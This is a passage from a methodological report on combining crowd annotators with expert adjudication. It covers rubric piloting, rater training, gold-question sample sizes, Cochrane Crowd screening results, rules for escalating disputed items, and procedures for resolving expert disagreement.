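The second annotators were researchers on the project, so an anonymous crowd would probably stray further from the author's meaning. Because each object had only one outside annotator, the study also can't show whether a disagreement came from an unclear criterion or from one person's odd reading. But the procedure takes little enough work that almost any project could copy it. Before the crowd starts, two or three outsiders apply the draft rubric to about 50 items. The expert then goes through every disagreement with them and rewrites the criteria that caused it.

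The expert should also check that applying the rubric leads to the same verdicts they would reach without it. A fair check needs items that were not used to write the rubric. Johnson and colleagues found that their rubrics matched the participants' majority on over 80% of the workshop images, but they point out that the same judgements had gone into writing the rubrics.

### Practice, feedback and examples

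Some expert knowledge is easier to show than to write down, and raters can learn it from practice items with immediate explanations of their mistakes. Angli Liu, Stephen Soderland and colleagues (2016) trained raters this way in *Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction*, where the task was to decide what a sentence says about two named things, such as that a person was born in a city. Their "Gated Instruction" combines an interactive tutorial, feedback on mistakes during training, and stricter screening of raters. Earlier projects had gained little from adding crowd labels to this kind of training data, but with Gated Instruction the trained system's F1 score rose from 0.40 to 0.60.

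The three parts were used together, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from teaching raters and how much from screening out weak ones. This matters in practice because teaching gives a project more usable raters, while screening shrinks the pool.

In *DEXA*, Zlabinger, Sabou and colleagues (2020) tried to help raters while they worked. Their raters marked the participants, treatments and outcomes in sentences from medical studies. All raters had general instructions with a few fixed examples. One group also saw similar sentences, labeled by experts, next to each sentence they marked. Individual raters' average agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.68 with the expert-labeled sentences and 0.40 without them.

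The results after majority voting are more interesting for a hybrid pipeline. With three votes per sentence, agreement with the experts compared as follows.

| What raters marked | Fixed examples only | With similar expert-labeled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Treatments | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Outcomes | 0.46 | 0.69 |

For participants, voting alone had already corrected most of the errors, and the examples added little. For outcomes, three votes without the examples stayed at 0.46, which suggests that raters shared a wrong idea of what counts as an outcome. The examples corrected some of this misunderstanding. The method needs existing expert labels, so it suits projects that extend an existing dataset. Raters may also copy the label of a similar sentence that differs in the one detail that matters.

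Two further experiments tested expert involvement while crowd workers were writing data rather than labeling it. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol for Difficult NLU Data Collection Tasks?*, randomly assigned workers to four ways of writing multiple-choice questions about a text. One approach trained the workers, then gave them feedback in rounds and kept those whose questions experts judged good. This produced more challenging questions, but the same process with other crowd workers as judges did not.

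In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) had linguists study sentence inference examples as they came in and adjust the instructions accordingly. The resulting test data was more challenging, and models trained on the data did better on some specialised tests but no better on data from other sources. Adding a chatroom where workers could talk to the linguists had no effect. Both teams measured how difficult or useful the data was for models, not how accurately the crowd labeled it, so the results apply only loosely here. Still, they suggest prioritising expert review of samples of each worker's output over conversation with workers.

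### Cochrane Crowd on easy and hard questions

The longest public record of a trained crowd comes from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews evidence on medical treatments. On its platform, Cochrane Crowd, volunteers read the titles and abstracts of studies to identify the relevant ones. Their main task is to decide whether an abstract describes a randomised trial, in which chance determines who gets which treatment. In *Working with a new kind of team*, Noel-Storr (2019) explains that each volunteer first works through 20 practice records. During the task, volunteers have a short guide with examples and a button that leads them through a series of questions when they are stuck. Four consecutive matching votes settle a record. If the votes disagree before then or someone votes "unsure", the record goes to a more senior contributor, called a "resolver". About 15% of records go to a resolver.

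Experts separately classified 6,041 of the same records. The crowd missed four trials and wrongly accepted 58 other records, which gives a sensitivity of 99.1% and a specificity of 99.0%. The task suits a crowd because trials often describe their design in the abstract, and a record either reports a randomised trial or it doesn't. Noel-Storr warns that subjective questions won't work well in this system, and notes that a significant share of the surveyed volunteers work, teach or study in a health-related field. An ordinary paid crowd might therefore need more training to reach the same accuracy.

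Later projects on the platform gave volunteers harder questions. In *Crowdsourcing the identification of studies for COVID-19-related Cochrane Rapid Reviews*, Noel-Storr, Gartlehner and colleagues (2022) had 101 volunteers screen 14,299 records for four reviews, on quarantine, infection control among health workers, universal screening, and treatment with plasma from recovered patients. The volunteers now had to judge the topic as well as the study design, and the eligible designs ranged from interviews to mathematical models. They had all passed the training for a related COVID-19 task, and for each review they had to score at least 80% on 16 new practice records. Each training module took three to five hours to build.

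Kennett, Chiocchia and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, used the crowd to look for trials of computer exercises that train people with social anxiety to direct their attention or interpret situations differently. The crowd found 109 of the 123 eligible studies. The researchers attribute the 14 misses to the training, which had only five practice records, and to the review also including trials with healthy participants, which are harder to recognise.

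| Task | Practice records | Sensitivity | Specificity | Records passed on as relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 20 | 99.1% | 99.0% | about 8% |
| Four COVID-19 reviews | 16 | 94–100% | 71–89% | 28% |
| Social anxiety review | 5 | 89% | 96% | 7% |

(The last column is calculated from the published counts. For the social anxiety review, those counts give a specificity of 94% against the final list of eligible studies. The reported 96% may refer to the team's earlier decisions on titles and abstracts.)

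The last column shows why the first three can't be read as a dose–response curve for practice records. In the COVID-19 reviews, only 60% to 65% of the eligible studies received three matching "possibly relevant" votes, yet the crowd was credited with finding 96% of them. That is possible only if disputed records counted as relevant. About 3,700 of the roughly 4,000 records that the crowd passed on were disputed. This explains most of the low specificity, and it also helped keep sensitivity high, since a single dissenting vote was enough to keep a study in. The social anxiety crowd passed on a much smaller share of its records, so it was more likely to miss eligible studies whatever its training.

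So Kennett and colleagues' explanation is plausible but untested. They are already running a second evaluation, but it may not separate the effects of the training materials and the agreement rule either, because it changes both. To find out what practice records contribute, someone would have to split one crowd randomly in half and give one half five records and the other twenty for the same task.

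The COVID-19 data also contain a hint of shared error. Single volunteers recognised between 84% and 89% of the eligible studies, depending on the review. If their errors had been independent, three volunteers in a row would have been expected to reject about 0.3 eligible studies across all four reviews, but they rejected four. One was a hospital's account of surviving the 2003 SARS outbreak, which belonged in the infection-control review although its abstract never mentions whether staff followed the rules. More practice would hardly have helped volunteers recognise that study, because the information was not in the text they saw.

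Accuracy on one task is therefore poor evidence of accuracy on another, even on the same platform. The Cochrane review *Effects of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination programmes* let the crowd replace one of two screeners. Its methods section cites the 99% figures for randomised trials. The team had built a new training module so that the crowd could look for non-randomised studies, but the section gives no accuracy figure for that task. The second screener, a member of the review team, limited the risk. Kennett and colleagues likewise advise that at least one reviewer may still need to screen everything.

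### How many gold questions it takes

Annotation projects use practice items to teach raters and gold questions to measure their accuracy. A common mistake is to expect a short test to do both. Suppose a good rater is right 90% of the time, a poor one is right 70% of the time, and the pass mark is 80%, as on Cochrane Crowd. The binomial distribution gives each rater's chance of passing.

| Gold questions | Correct answers needed | Good rater passes | Poor rater passes |
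|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 92% | 53% |
| 16 | 13 | 93% | 25% |
| 20 | 16 | 96% | 24% |
| 30 | 24 | 97% | 16% |
| 50 | 40 | 99% | 8% |
| 100 | 80 | over 99% | 2% |

With five questions, the poor rater is more likely to pass than to fail. With 40 questions and a pass mark of 33, the good rater passes 96% of the time and the poor one 6%, so about 40 questions is a sensible minimum for decisions about individual raters. Distinguishing a rater who is 90% accurate from one who is 80% accurate with similar confidence takes about 130 questions.

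Noel-Storr and colleagues cite an analysis that put the best size for a qualification test at 10 to 15 records. The two figures suit different purposes. An entry test only has to keep out people who haven't understood the task, because several votes per item will make up for a mediocre rater's mistakes. A project that wants to weight votes, pay bonuses or dismiss people needs the larger number, which it can reach gradually by hiding gold questions in the normal work.

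If one item in 20 is a gold question, a rater has to label 800 items to answer 40 of them. Volunteers in the COVID-19 reviews screened an average of 268 records each, so at that rate they would have answered about 13 gold questions. For most raters, a project therefore has to combine gold questions with a model such as Dawid and Skene's, which also learns from votes on ordinary items.

The mix of gold questions matters as much as the number. If 85% of the gold answers are medically correct, a rater who accepts everything scores 85% and passes. The medical project most needs raters who can reject plausible mistakes, and measuring that skill requires about 40 *incorrect* gold answers with a separate pass mark. The same problem arises in a trial on training novice screeners. Its protocol, *Training and Experience in Study Selection (TESS)*, calls for 219 records to tell a kappa of 0.51 from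 one of 0.71 with 80% power. It assumes that a fifth of the records, or about 44, are eligible.

Errors in the gold labels further increase the number of gold questions needed. If one gold label in ten is wrong, the good rater's expected score falls from 90% to 82% and the poor rater's from 70% to 66%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, so the project needs nearly twice as many questions to tell the two raters apart. Two experts should therefore label the gold questions independently, even if the project can't afford that for anything else. They should also leave out items where the "right" answer is only the opinion of one school of thought, or the project will remove raters for holding a different one.

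*Cost-efficient Crowdsourcing for Span-based Sequence Labeling* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to score raters with fewer expert labels. When raters agree closely on an item, the system treats their majority vote as correct and scores each of them against it. An expert labels the item only when they disagree. In simulations of two tasks in which raters mark words in sentences, this method cut costs by up to 66%, and at best the annotations were as good as when experts scored every sentence.

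The simulations favoured the method, though, because the researchers generated missing annotations by shifting, stretching or shortening the experts' own markings. This produces scattered errors, not the same wrong answer from many raters. If a medical answer contained a persuasive mistake, the system would penalise the raters who objected, just as the Dawid–Skene model does. A project can guard against this by including gold questions that most untrained raters get wrong, such as the one with the reassuring answer that recommends loperamide for a two-year-old.

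## Choosing which items go to an expert

Training and rubrics reduce the number of wrong labels, but some items still need an expert's decision. Having the expert read every item would defeat the purpose of using a crowd, so a project needs a rule for choosing which items to escalate. The simplest rule is to escalate every item on which the raters disagree. A project can also escalate the items whose labels are least certain according to a statistical model of the raters, predict which items will be hard before anyone votes, or look for the item whose expert label would most improve the labels of the others.

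### Escalating every disagreement

Several raters label each item independently. If they all agree, the project accepts their label, and if even one dissents, an expert decides.

*CROWD-IN-THE-LOOP* (Wang, Akbik and colleagues, 2017) published the vote counts needed to measure how well this works. The task was semantic role labeling, or marking who did what to whom in a sentence. A program first labeled 250 sentences. Five native English speakers then checked its output by each answering 2,549 questions, such as "Who is helping in this sentence?", and the study compared their answers with existing expert labels.

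| Raters who agreed | Tasks | Majority right | Majority wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5 | 1,801 | 1,679 | 122 | 7% |
| 4 of 5 | 436 | 376 | 60 | 14% |
| 3 of 5 | 278 | 187 | 91 | 33% |
| No majority | 34 | 0 | 34 | 100% |
| Total | 2,549 | 2,242 | 307 | 12% |

The crowd alone was right on 88.0% of the tasks. Escalating every disagreement would send 748 tasks (29.3%) to the expert. An expert who made no mistakes would correct the 185 errors among them and raise accuracy to 95.2%. The other 122 errors (40% of the total) would remain because all five raters gave the same wrong answer, so the expert would never see those tasks.

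Chance alone can't explain so many unanimous errors. The counts imply that the average rater was wrong on at most 18% of the tasks. If the errors had been independent and the tasks equally hard, all five raters would have been wrong on fewer than one task in the whole set. One of the 122 unanimous errors concerned a sentence in which the investment firm Vanguard was adding phone representatives to help investors get through. All five raters said that Vanguard was helping, but under the experts' labeling scheme, the helpers were the representatives.

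More generally, the share of wrong labels after escalation is

$$\text{remaining error} = u + e \times a$$

where $u$ is the share of all items on which the crowd is unanimously wrong, $e$ is the share escalated, and $a$ is the adjudicator's error rate on the escalated items. In this dataset, an adjudicator who is wrong 10% of the time leaves an error of 4.8% + 29.3% × 10% = 7.7%, so accuracy is 92.3% instead of 95.2%. An adjudicator who is wrong on 25% of the disputed tasks does no better than the majority vote. On the four-to-one tasks the limit is lower, at 14%, because that is how often the crowd's own answer was wrong.

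Projects should therefore measure $a$ on disputed items, which are probably harder than average for experts too. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had experts check sections of chatbots' medical answers that someone suspected contained an error. When two medical experts judged the same section, they disagreed in 22 of 114 cases. If each section has one right verdict, at least one expert was wrong in each disagreement, so their average error rate was at least about 10%.

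A project can save expert time by accepting a label when at least four of five raters agree. In Wang and colleagues' data, this would cut the tasks sent to experts from 748 to 312, and accuracy would still reach 92.9% if the expert made no errors. The 60 wrong answers with four-to-one votes would then count towards $u$. When raters give scores instead of labels, experts can start with the tasks whose scores are most spread out. *VisJudge-Bench* (2025) used a variant of this for ratings of charts. It processed the crowd's ratings in four ways and first showed experts the tasks where the resulting scores differed most.

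Raters can also say when they are unsure. In *VeriTrail* (2025), annotators checked claims against evidence, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) fell to 0.38 on claims where at least one of them had reported uncertainty. An "unsure" button is easy to add, but it won't flag items on which raters confidently make the same mistake.

Reducing $u$ requires information from outside the votes. Cecil and Freedman used a language model, GPT-5, as an additional checker, and it flagged 389 sections in which the first annotators had marked no error. Across all 834 sections that went to adjudication, the medical experts confirmed 530 of the 592 errors GPT-5 flagged, but they found errors in 173 sections it had not flagged. The experts read the comments on each suspected error before deciding, which may have made them more likely to confirm it. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), which used four models as voters,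 sent every split vote to experts and kept the unanimous items as candidates for an audit to check for shared errors.

### Escalating the least certain labels

The second rule accounts for who cast the votes. The project team fits a model such as Dawid and Skene's to all the votes, then sorts the items by the probability of their leading label, lowest first. The expert works down the list until time runs out. This makes the expert's workload predictable, whereas reviewing every disagreement would make it depend on how often the crowd disagrees.

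When the least certain labels go to the expert first, a unanimous item can come before a disputed one. In the earlier Dawid–Skene example, three lenient raters judged a batch of mostly incorrect answers. When two of them accepted an answer and the third rejected it, the model gave an 89% probability that the answer was incorrect. If all three accept an answer, the same calculation gives only an 82% probability that it is correct. The unanimous label is less certain because correct answers are rare in this batch and acceptance by three lenient raters is limited evidence that an answer is correct.

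This rule can therefore catch some unanimous errors that the disagreement rule misses, provided the model has enough votes from each rater to estimate that rater's error rate. It still fails on errors the raters share, because a persuasive wrong answer that all five accept can end up at the bottom of the expert's list.

### Predicting which items will be hard

A router is a program that sends each item to either the crowd or an expert before anyone has voted on it. To train one, a team needs a sample of items with both crowd votes and expert labels. The team marks an item as easy if every rater matched the expert label and as hard otherwise, then trains a classifier to predict this from the item's features. New items predicted to be hard go straight to the expert.

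Wang and colleagues built a router that used features such as the type of question, the grammatical role it asked about and the length of the sentence. The "hard" class included tasks that all five raters got wrong, so the router could learn to recognise shared errors that can't be detected from the votes. They scored the final annotations by F1, which combines the share of marked roles that were right with the share of true roles that were found.

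| Method | Tasks sent to experts | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority only | 0% | 0.90 |
| Every disagreement | 27.3% | 0.91 |
| Random choice | 33.6% | 0.90 |
| Router | 33.6% | 0.94 |

The router beat the disagreement rule by three points. It used somewhat more expert work but gave the crowd a third fewer tasks. Choosing tasks at random, with the same amount of expert work, gained nothing over the crowd alone, so the router's advantage came from choosing better tasks to send to experts.

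There are several reasons to expect less in practice. The experiment simulated the expert from existing expert labels, so the expert never made a mistake. Training the router also used expert labels for 80% of the tasks (about 2,000), which a new project would have to pay for first. The router predicted the class correctly 96% of the time, which is surprisingly high given that one careless vote can make a task "hard". Each sentence produced about ten tasks, so if tasks from the same sentence were in both the training and test data, the test was too easy. Finally, sending only the 2.2% of tasks without a majority to the perfect expert lowered F1 from 0.90 to 0.88. It is hard to see how correct answers could do that, so a difference of two or three points in this experiment is weaker evidence than it looks.

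The study also reports a "correctness" of 0.88 for the disagreement rule and 0.95 for the router. These figures can't be compared with the 95.2% calculated above because they count individual crowd answers instead of majority answers and come from the 20% of tasks set aside for testing.

In *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance*, Yang, Tar and colleagues (2019) showed how to train a router with far fewer expert labels. Crowd raters had marked the participants, treatments and outcomes in 4,741 abstracts of medical trials. The researchers trained a model on nine-tenths of these annotations, had it annotate the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every abstract was covered. They counted a sentence as difficult if the model's annotations differed from the crowd's. For treatments, this measure had a correlation of 0.71 with true difficulty on a small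 expert-labeled test set. They then trained a second model to predict the difficulty from the sentence alone.

Experts re-annotated the treatments in the 1,000 abstracts with the most difficult sentences and in 1,000 abstracts chosen at random. The study then trained a program on each mixture of expert and crowd annotations and tested how well it found treatments in new abstracts.

| Annotations used for training | F1 |
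|---|---|
| Crowd only | 65.25 |
| Experts on 1,000 random abstracts, crowd on the rest | 68.34 |
| Experts on the 1,000 hardest abstracts, crowd on the rest | 70.33 |
| Experts on both sets, crowd on the rest | 70.60 |

Experts improved the result even on random abstracts, and choosing the hardest ones added two points. Re-annotating only the 600 hardest gave 68.1, about the same as re-annotating 1,000 random ones. Most of the gain came from treatments the crowd had missed, which suggests that crowd workers lacked medical vocabulary. Part of the advantage may come from the selection method, though, because abstracts were chosen by their number of difficult sentences. They were probably longer than average, so each may have given the experts more to mark.

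Yang and colleagues also compared their difficulty scores with agreement among the raters and found correlations of only 0.30 to 0.34. So a project that sent experts the sentences raters disagreed on would have chosen a rather different set from one that used the difficulty scores.

### Difficulty is only part of the gain

Experts may also get the hardest items wrong, so those items aren't always the best use of an expert. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes the same problem in passing questions from a small language model to a large one. The small model already gets the easiest questions right, and both models fail on the hardest, so escalation helps most with the questions in between. On a set of maths problems, ranking by difficulty was barely better than chance at finding those that only the large model could solve (0.522 against 0.5).

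For a human pipeline, the expected benefit of escalating item *i* can be written as

$$g_i = w_i\,(c_i - a_i)$$

where $c_i$ is the probability that the crowd's label is wrong, $a_i$ is the probability that the adjudicator would be wrong, and $w_i$ measures how much an error on this item matters. Suppose the crowd is wrong 90% of the time on one kind of medical question and the expert 85%. Escalating such a question lowers the expected error by 5 points. On a kind where the crowd is wrong 40% of the time and the expert 5%, it lowers it by 35 points, so the easier question should go first.

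*Mix and Match* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018) tested a rule based on $w_i$. Comparing search engines requires people to judge whether each document is relevant to a topic, and errors on documents near the top of the results distort the comparison most. The study sent those documents to trusted assessors from NIST, the US standards institute, and the rest to the crowd. It then checked whether the search engines ranked in the same order as they did with NIST labels alone. The rule consistently did better than choosing documents at random on a 2014 collection, where the crowd's majority agreed with NIST 80% of the time, but not on a 2009 collection, where they agreed only 65% of the time. With that many crowd errors, the less important documents may also have needed expert attention.

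Kutlu and colleagues also tried sending whole topics to NIST, starting with those on which the crowd was least accurate. The two orderings reached an accepted level of agreement (a Kendall's tau of 0.9) with trusted labels for 15–20% of the documents in the 2014 collection and 55% in the 2009 one. They used the NIST labels to choose the topics, so the result indicates how much a very good prediction of topic difficulty could save. They left the prediction to later work.

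### Validating the item that helps the others most

An expert's answer also provides evidence about the raters, which can change labels on items the expert never sees. In an example from *Answer validation for generic crowdsourcing tasks with minimal efforts* (Nguyen, Duong and colleagues, 2017), five raters count the objects in four pictures.

| Picture | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Rater D | Rater E | True count |
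|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

Having the expert check picture 3 improves two labels, while checking picture 2 would only confirm what most raters said. On picture 3, the expert corrects the leading count of 4 and shows that only rater C was right. Giving C more weight then breaks the tie on picture 1 in favour of 7, which is also correct.

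The rule turns this into a repeated calculation:

1. Fit a model to the votes to get the probability of each label for each item.
2. Measure the total uncertainty $H$ as the sum of the items' entropies. An item's entropy is zero if one label has a probability of 100%, and it is highest if all labels are equally likely.
3. For each item *o* and each possible label *l*, recalculate the total uncertainty as if the expert had already chosen *l*.
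4. Average these results, weighted by the current probability $p(o,l)$ of each label, and find the item with the largest expected reduction, $G(o) = H - \sum_l p(o,l)\,H_{o=l}$.
5. Ask the expert about that item, treat the answer as certain, and start again.

Nguyen and colleagues combined this with a second strategy, which picks items likely to expose careless raters. They compared the combination with repeatedly asking the expert about the item with the highest entropy, a version of the confidence rule above. On 192 image-processing items, the expert had to check 10% of the items to bring the share of correct labels above 90% with the combined method, and about 40% with the confidence rule. With 15% checked, the combined method removed at least half of the original errors on each of the three datasets plotted in the paper.

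That is a large saving, but the datasets had only 108 to 453 items, and the expert was again simulated from known answers. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of the calculation from the benefit of looking for careless raters. The method should work best when raters differ widely in quality, because an expert's answer then shows which raters to trust. If all the raters share a misconception about antibiotics, an expert's answer can't identify a better rater. An item they all mislabel in the same way also has almost no entropy, so the calculation will rarely select it.

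In the study's small test with five real experts, the experts made no mistakes on one dataset, but 10% of their answers on another were wrong. The crowd's combined answer was also wrong in every such case. The researchers had expected such errors, because an expert who sees the crowd's votes is more likely to confirm a wrong answer than to overrule a right one. Experts are therefore likely to have a higher error rate on the items the crowd got wrong.

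None of these studies tested all four rules on the same items. For a short project, escalating disagreements is a sensible default because it needs no training data. The confidence rule is a better choice once the raters' error rates are known. A router is worth training when thousands of similar items remain to be labeled. Its training data should include expert labels for some items on which the crowd agreed, because a router trained only on past disputes can't learn to recognize errors the raters share.

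### When a disagreement is not an error

All these rules assume that each item has one correct label. Critics object that raters may disagree because the item is ambiguous, in which case an expert's verdict replaces several reasonable readings with one. Wawer and Chudziak (2026) point out in *Knowing When to Escalate* that a split vote on whether a comment is hateful can come from different values, missing context, unclear policy or careless raters, and that the size of the split doesn't show which of these caused it.

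Some researchers propose looking at the reasons behind the votes. They had five copies of a language model judge each comment from different points of view, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, and explain their decisions. When the copies gave similar reasons but reached opposite verdicts, the researchers treated the case as a possible conflict of values. They then used a signal based on both reasons and verdicts to look for the quarter of 1,000 comments on which human annotators disagreed most. The signal ranked a comment from that quarter above one of the others 72% of the time, compared with 66% for the split in the copies' votes alone. The improvement is modest, and the signal doesn't show why people disagree or whether an expert could settle the disagreement.

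How much the objection matters depends on the task. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labeled examples independently and then discussed their disagreements. They resolved nearly all of them, and 69% of the changes went in the same direction, which the study attributes to contradictions that one expert had overlooked. Most of those disagreements were therefore errors. In *VeriTrail*, a review of annotators' disputes found both errors and reasonable differences of interpretation. A unanimous vote can also hide ambiguity. In ordinary English, Vanguard was arguably helping its investors, and the five raters' answer was wrong mainly because the labeling scheme followed a stricter convention.

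An expert can resolve some split votes on medical answers but not others. If raters split over whether simvastatin is safe with grapefruit juice, that is a good reason to call an expert, because the question has a factual answer. If they split over an answer about a child's dose because the parent never mentioned the child's age, the expert can only guess too.

The adjudicator's form should offer "more than one label is defensible" and "information is missing" alongside the ordinary labels. If information is missing, the project can add an assumption to the rubric and send similar items back to the crowd. If several labels are defensible, the project has to choose between keeping all the votes and merging them into one label. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) places this decision before adjudication. It is better to decide before the first item reaches an expert, because an adjudicator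 who must pick a single label will pick one even when more than one is acceptable.

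## Adjudicating the disputed items

An escalated item comes with several conflicting votes and perhaps some comments. The project has to decide how many experts judge the item, how much of this information they see, and what happens if they disagree too. A poor choice can undo the crowd's work. In one Cochrane Crowd project, volunteers flagged every study that a review needed, but the adjudicator then rejected 16% of those studies.

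### Four ways to reach a final decision

The procedure that takes the least work lets one adjudicator decide. In *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy in patients with diabetes*, three ophthalmologists graded each retinal photograph, and if they disagreed, one of two consultants with at least 14 years' experience decided. A milder version gives the adjudicator's grade the same weight as the others. In *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography*, a third person graded the photograph when the first two disagreed, and the final grade was the median of the three. If the first two grades are "mild" and "moderate" and the third is "proliferative" (the most severe), the final grade is "moderate".

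Two adjudicators can work independently, with a rule, set in advance, for resolving disagreements. The rule should depend on which mistake does more harm. Suppose each adjudicator misses 20% of dangerous medical answers and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones, and their errors are independent. If one objection is enough to label an answer incorrect, the pair misses 4% of the dangerous answers but rejects 19% of the sound ones. If both have to object, the pair misses 36% of the dangerous answers and rejects 1% of the sound ones.

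A panel of three or more can vote, but there may be no majority if there are more than two labels. In *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy*, three consultants graded 1,001 eyes, and the researchers discarded any eye that received three different grades. Discarding those eyes removes some of the hardest cases, so a tool tested on the remaining eyes may look more accurate than it would in a clinic. The most expensive option is for the panel to discuss each disputed item until everyone agrees.

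| Procedure | What adjudicators see | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| One adjudicator | The item and the rubric, then the raters' reasons | The verdict before and after reading the reasons |
| Two adjudicators and a tie rule | The item and the rubric, but not each other's verdict | Both verdicts, and whether the tie rule decided the label |
| Panel vote | The item and the rubric | Every vote, including those on items without a majority |
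| Discussion to consensus | The item alone, then the other members' verdicts and arguments | First verdicts, arguments and any remaining dissent |

In the first row, the expert sees the raters' reasons late because they can both help and mislead. A comment may point to an error the expert would have overlooked, but a confident, mistaken comment may lead the expert to a wrong verdict. Cecil and Freedman had adjudicators judge each section of a chatbot's answer before reading any comments. In 12% of these first judgements, the medical experts said they needed more research. After reading the comments, they decided that some of those sections contained an error, as did some sections in which they had first seen none. A project that records both verdicts can count such changes and ask a second expert to check a sample of them.

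Adjudicators should also work from the same material as the raters. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a study of patients with a blood cancer, a senior haematologist settled disagreements using the same records as the annotators, up to the same cut-off date. Without the cut-off, the haematologist might have known how a patient's illness later developed and marked a reasonable answer wrong. The study also recorded whether each disagreement would have changed a clinical decision, a useful field on any adjudication form.

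### How one resolver lost eight studies

In *Crowdsourcing citation-screening in a mixed-studies systematic review* (2021), Noel-Storr, Redmond and colleagues asked Cochrane Crowd volunteers to screen 9,546 titles and abstracts. The review was about training health workers to use cardiotocography, which monitors a baby's heart rate during labour. Three volunteers had to agree to settle a record. Records with any disagreement or "unsure" vote went to a single resolver, who received 677 of them (7.1%). The review's own researchers screened the same records separately, read the promising papers in full and included 50 studies.

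The 78 volunteers missed none of those 50 studies, since each one received at least one vote of "potentially relevant" or "unsure". The resolver then rejected eight of them, so the final sensitivity was 84%.

The resolver was a highly experienced volunteer and data curation specialist. Cochrane Crowd chooses resolvers for their screening record, not their knowledge of a review's subject, so the result doesn't show that a crowd can beat subject experts. But it does show that an adjudicator's overall error rate can be a poor measure of how many relevant studies are lost. The eight wrong rejections were about 1% of the 677 disputed records but 16% of the studies the reviewers were looking for.

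The published totals imply that the resolver correctly removed between 496 and 669 records, or 62 to 84 for each eligible study it lost. The review team spent about four seconds on an average record, so the resolver saved one reader roughly four to six minutes per lost study. Disputed abstracts probably take longer, but the time saved is still far too little to justify losing eligible studies in a review that aims to find everything.

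The researchers repeated the task with 85 new volunteers. This time two resolvers independently judged all 889 disputed records, and a record stayed in if either of them voted to keep it. The resolvers lost no eligible studies, but the crowd had unanimously rejected two, which left 48 of 50, or 96% (the figure in the paper's abstract is 94%). Specificity hardly changed, at 98.4% compared with 98.6% before.

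Both studies that the second crowd missed were among the eight that the first resolver had rejected. Cochrane Crowd highlights keywords to help volunteers, but one of these abstracts had a single highlighted word and the other had none. Noel-Storr and colleagues suspect that the lack of highlighting influenced the votes. If so, a feature meant to help volunteers led them to make the same mistake, which the resolvers had no chance to correct.

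The repeat changed the crowd, the number of resolvers and the tie rule together, so we can't tell from it how much a second resolver helps on its own. The tie rule was probably essential, because if both resolvers had needed to approve a record, adding the second one could only have increased the number of lost studies.

The study's first crowd finished about 16 days sooner than the review team, but used more than twice as much working time. The crowd took 33 hours from start to finish, with many volunteers working at once, and the review team took 410. Volunteers averaged 6.06 seconds per record, with three votes on most records, which comes to 46 to 48 hours of work. The researchers averaged 3.96 seconds, with two votes per record, or about 21 hours. Both totals leave out the resolvers' work and the time spent building the training module.

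### When adjudication makes the labels worse

Escalation improves the labels only if the adjudicator is wrong less often than the crowd *on the escalated items*. In Wang and colleagues' semantic role labeling data, the majority vote was wrong on 185 of the 748 disputed tasks, counting ties as errors. An adjudicator with error rate $a$ would leave $748a$ errors instead, so the break-even point is

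$$a^* = \frac{185}{748} = 24.7\%$$

Above that rate, the expert's decisions make the labels worse. The exact limit depends on how ties are handled. If random choices settled half of the 34 ties correctly, the crowd would make 168 errors on these tasks and the limit would fall to 22.5%.

An adjudicator who improves the labels overall can still make them worse on the four-to-one votes, where the crowd was wrong only 13.8% of the time. The next table shows the accuracy of the final labels under each policy, assuming the adjudicator is equally accurate on all disputed tasks. Majority vote alone gives 88.0%.

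| Adjudicator's error rate | All 748 disputed tasks escalated | Only the 312 tasks without four matching votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.2% | 92.9% |
| 10% | 92.3% | 91.6% |
| 20% | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| 30% | 86.4% | 89.2% |

With an adjudicator who is wrong 20% of the time, the project gets better labels from less than half as much expert work.

Error rates of this size are realistic. Cecil and Freedman also recruited fact-checkers as adjudicators, and when two of them judged the same section, they disagreed in 66 of 203 cases. If each section has one right verdict, their average error rate was at least 16%, compared with at least about 10% for the medical experts. The adjudicators' background matters too, since medical experts and fact-checkers reached the same verdict on only about 73% of sections. Adjudicators who make this many errors can still be well worth hiring if the crowd is much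 worse. In that study, individual first-pass annotators found only about a fifth of the errors marked in the final labels.

A project can estimate its adjudicator's error rate by adding disputed items with known answers to the queue. An adjudicator who gets 9 of 60 wrong has an estimated error rate of 15%, plus or minus about nine points. That is just enough to conclude that the true rate is below 24.7%, but not that it is below 13.8%.

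### Voting compared with discussion

Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, on a five-step scale from none to proliferative. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues had three retina specialists independently grade 1,813 usable photographs. The specialists then discussed every photograph they disagreed on until they reached consensus.

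After discussion, the panel graded 210 photographs as moderate or worse. Before discussion, the individual specialists had identified between 74% and 82% of these, and their majority grade was moderate or worse for 88.1%, leaving out 25 photographs. Discussion changed the majority grade on 113 photographs, 97 of which received a more severe grade.

The direction of these changes suggests why discussion helped. Early signs of the disease include microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that a specialist can easily overlook. If one specialist notices a microaneurysm and two don't, a vote produces the wrong grade, but in a discussion the one who saw it can point it out. Discussion should also help with a medical answer that is sound except for one wrong dose, because once one expert spots the dose, the others can check it.

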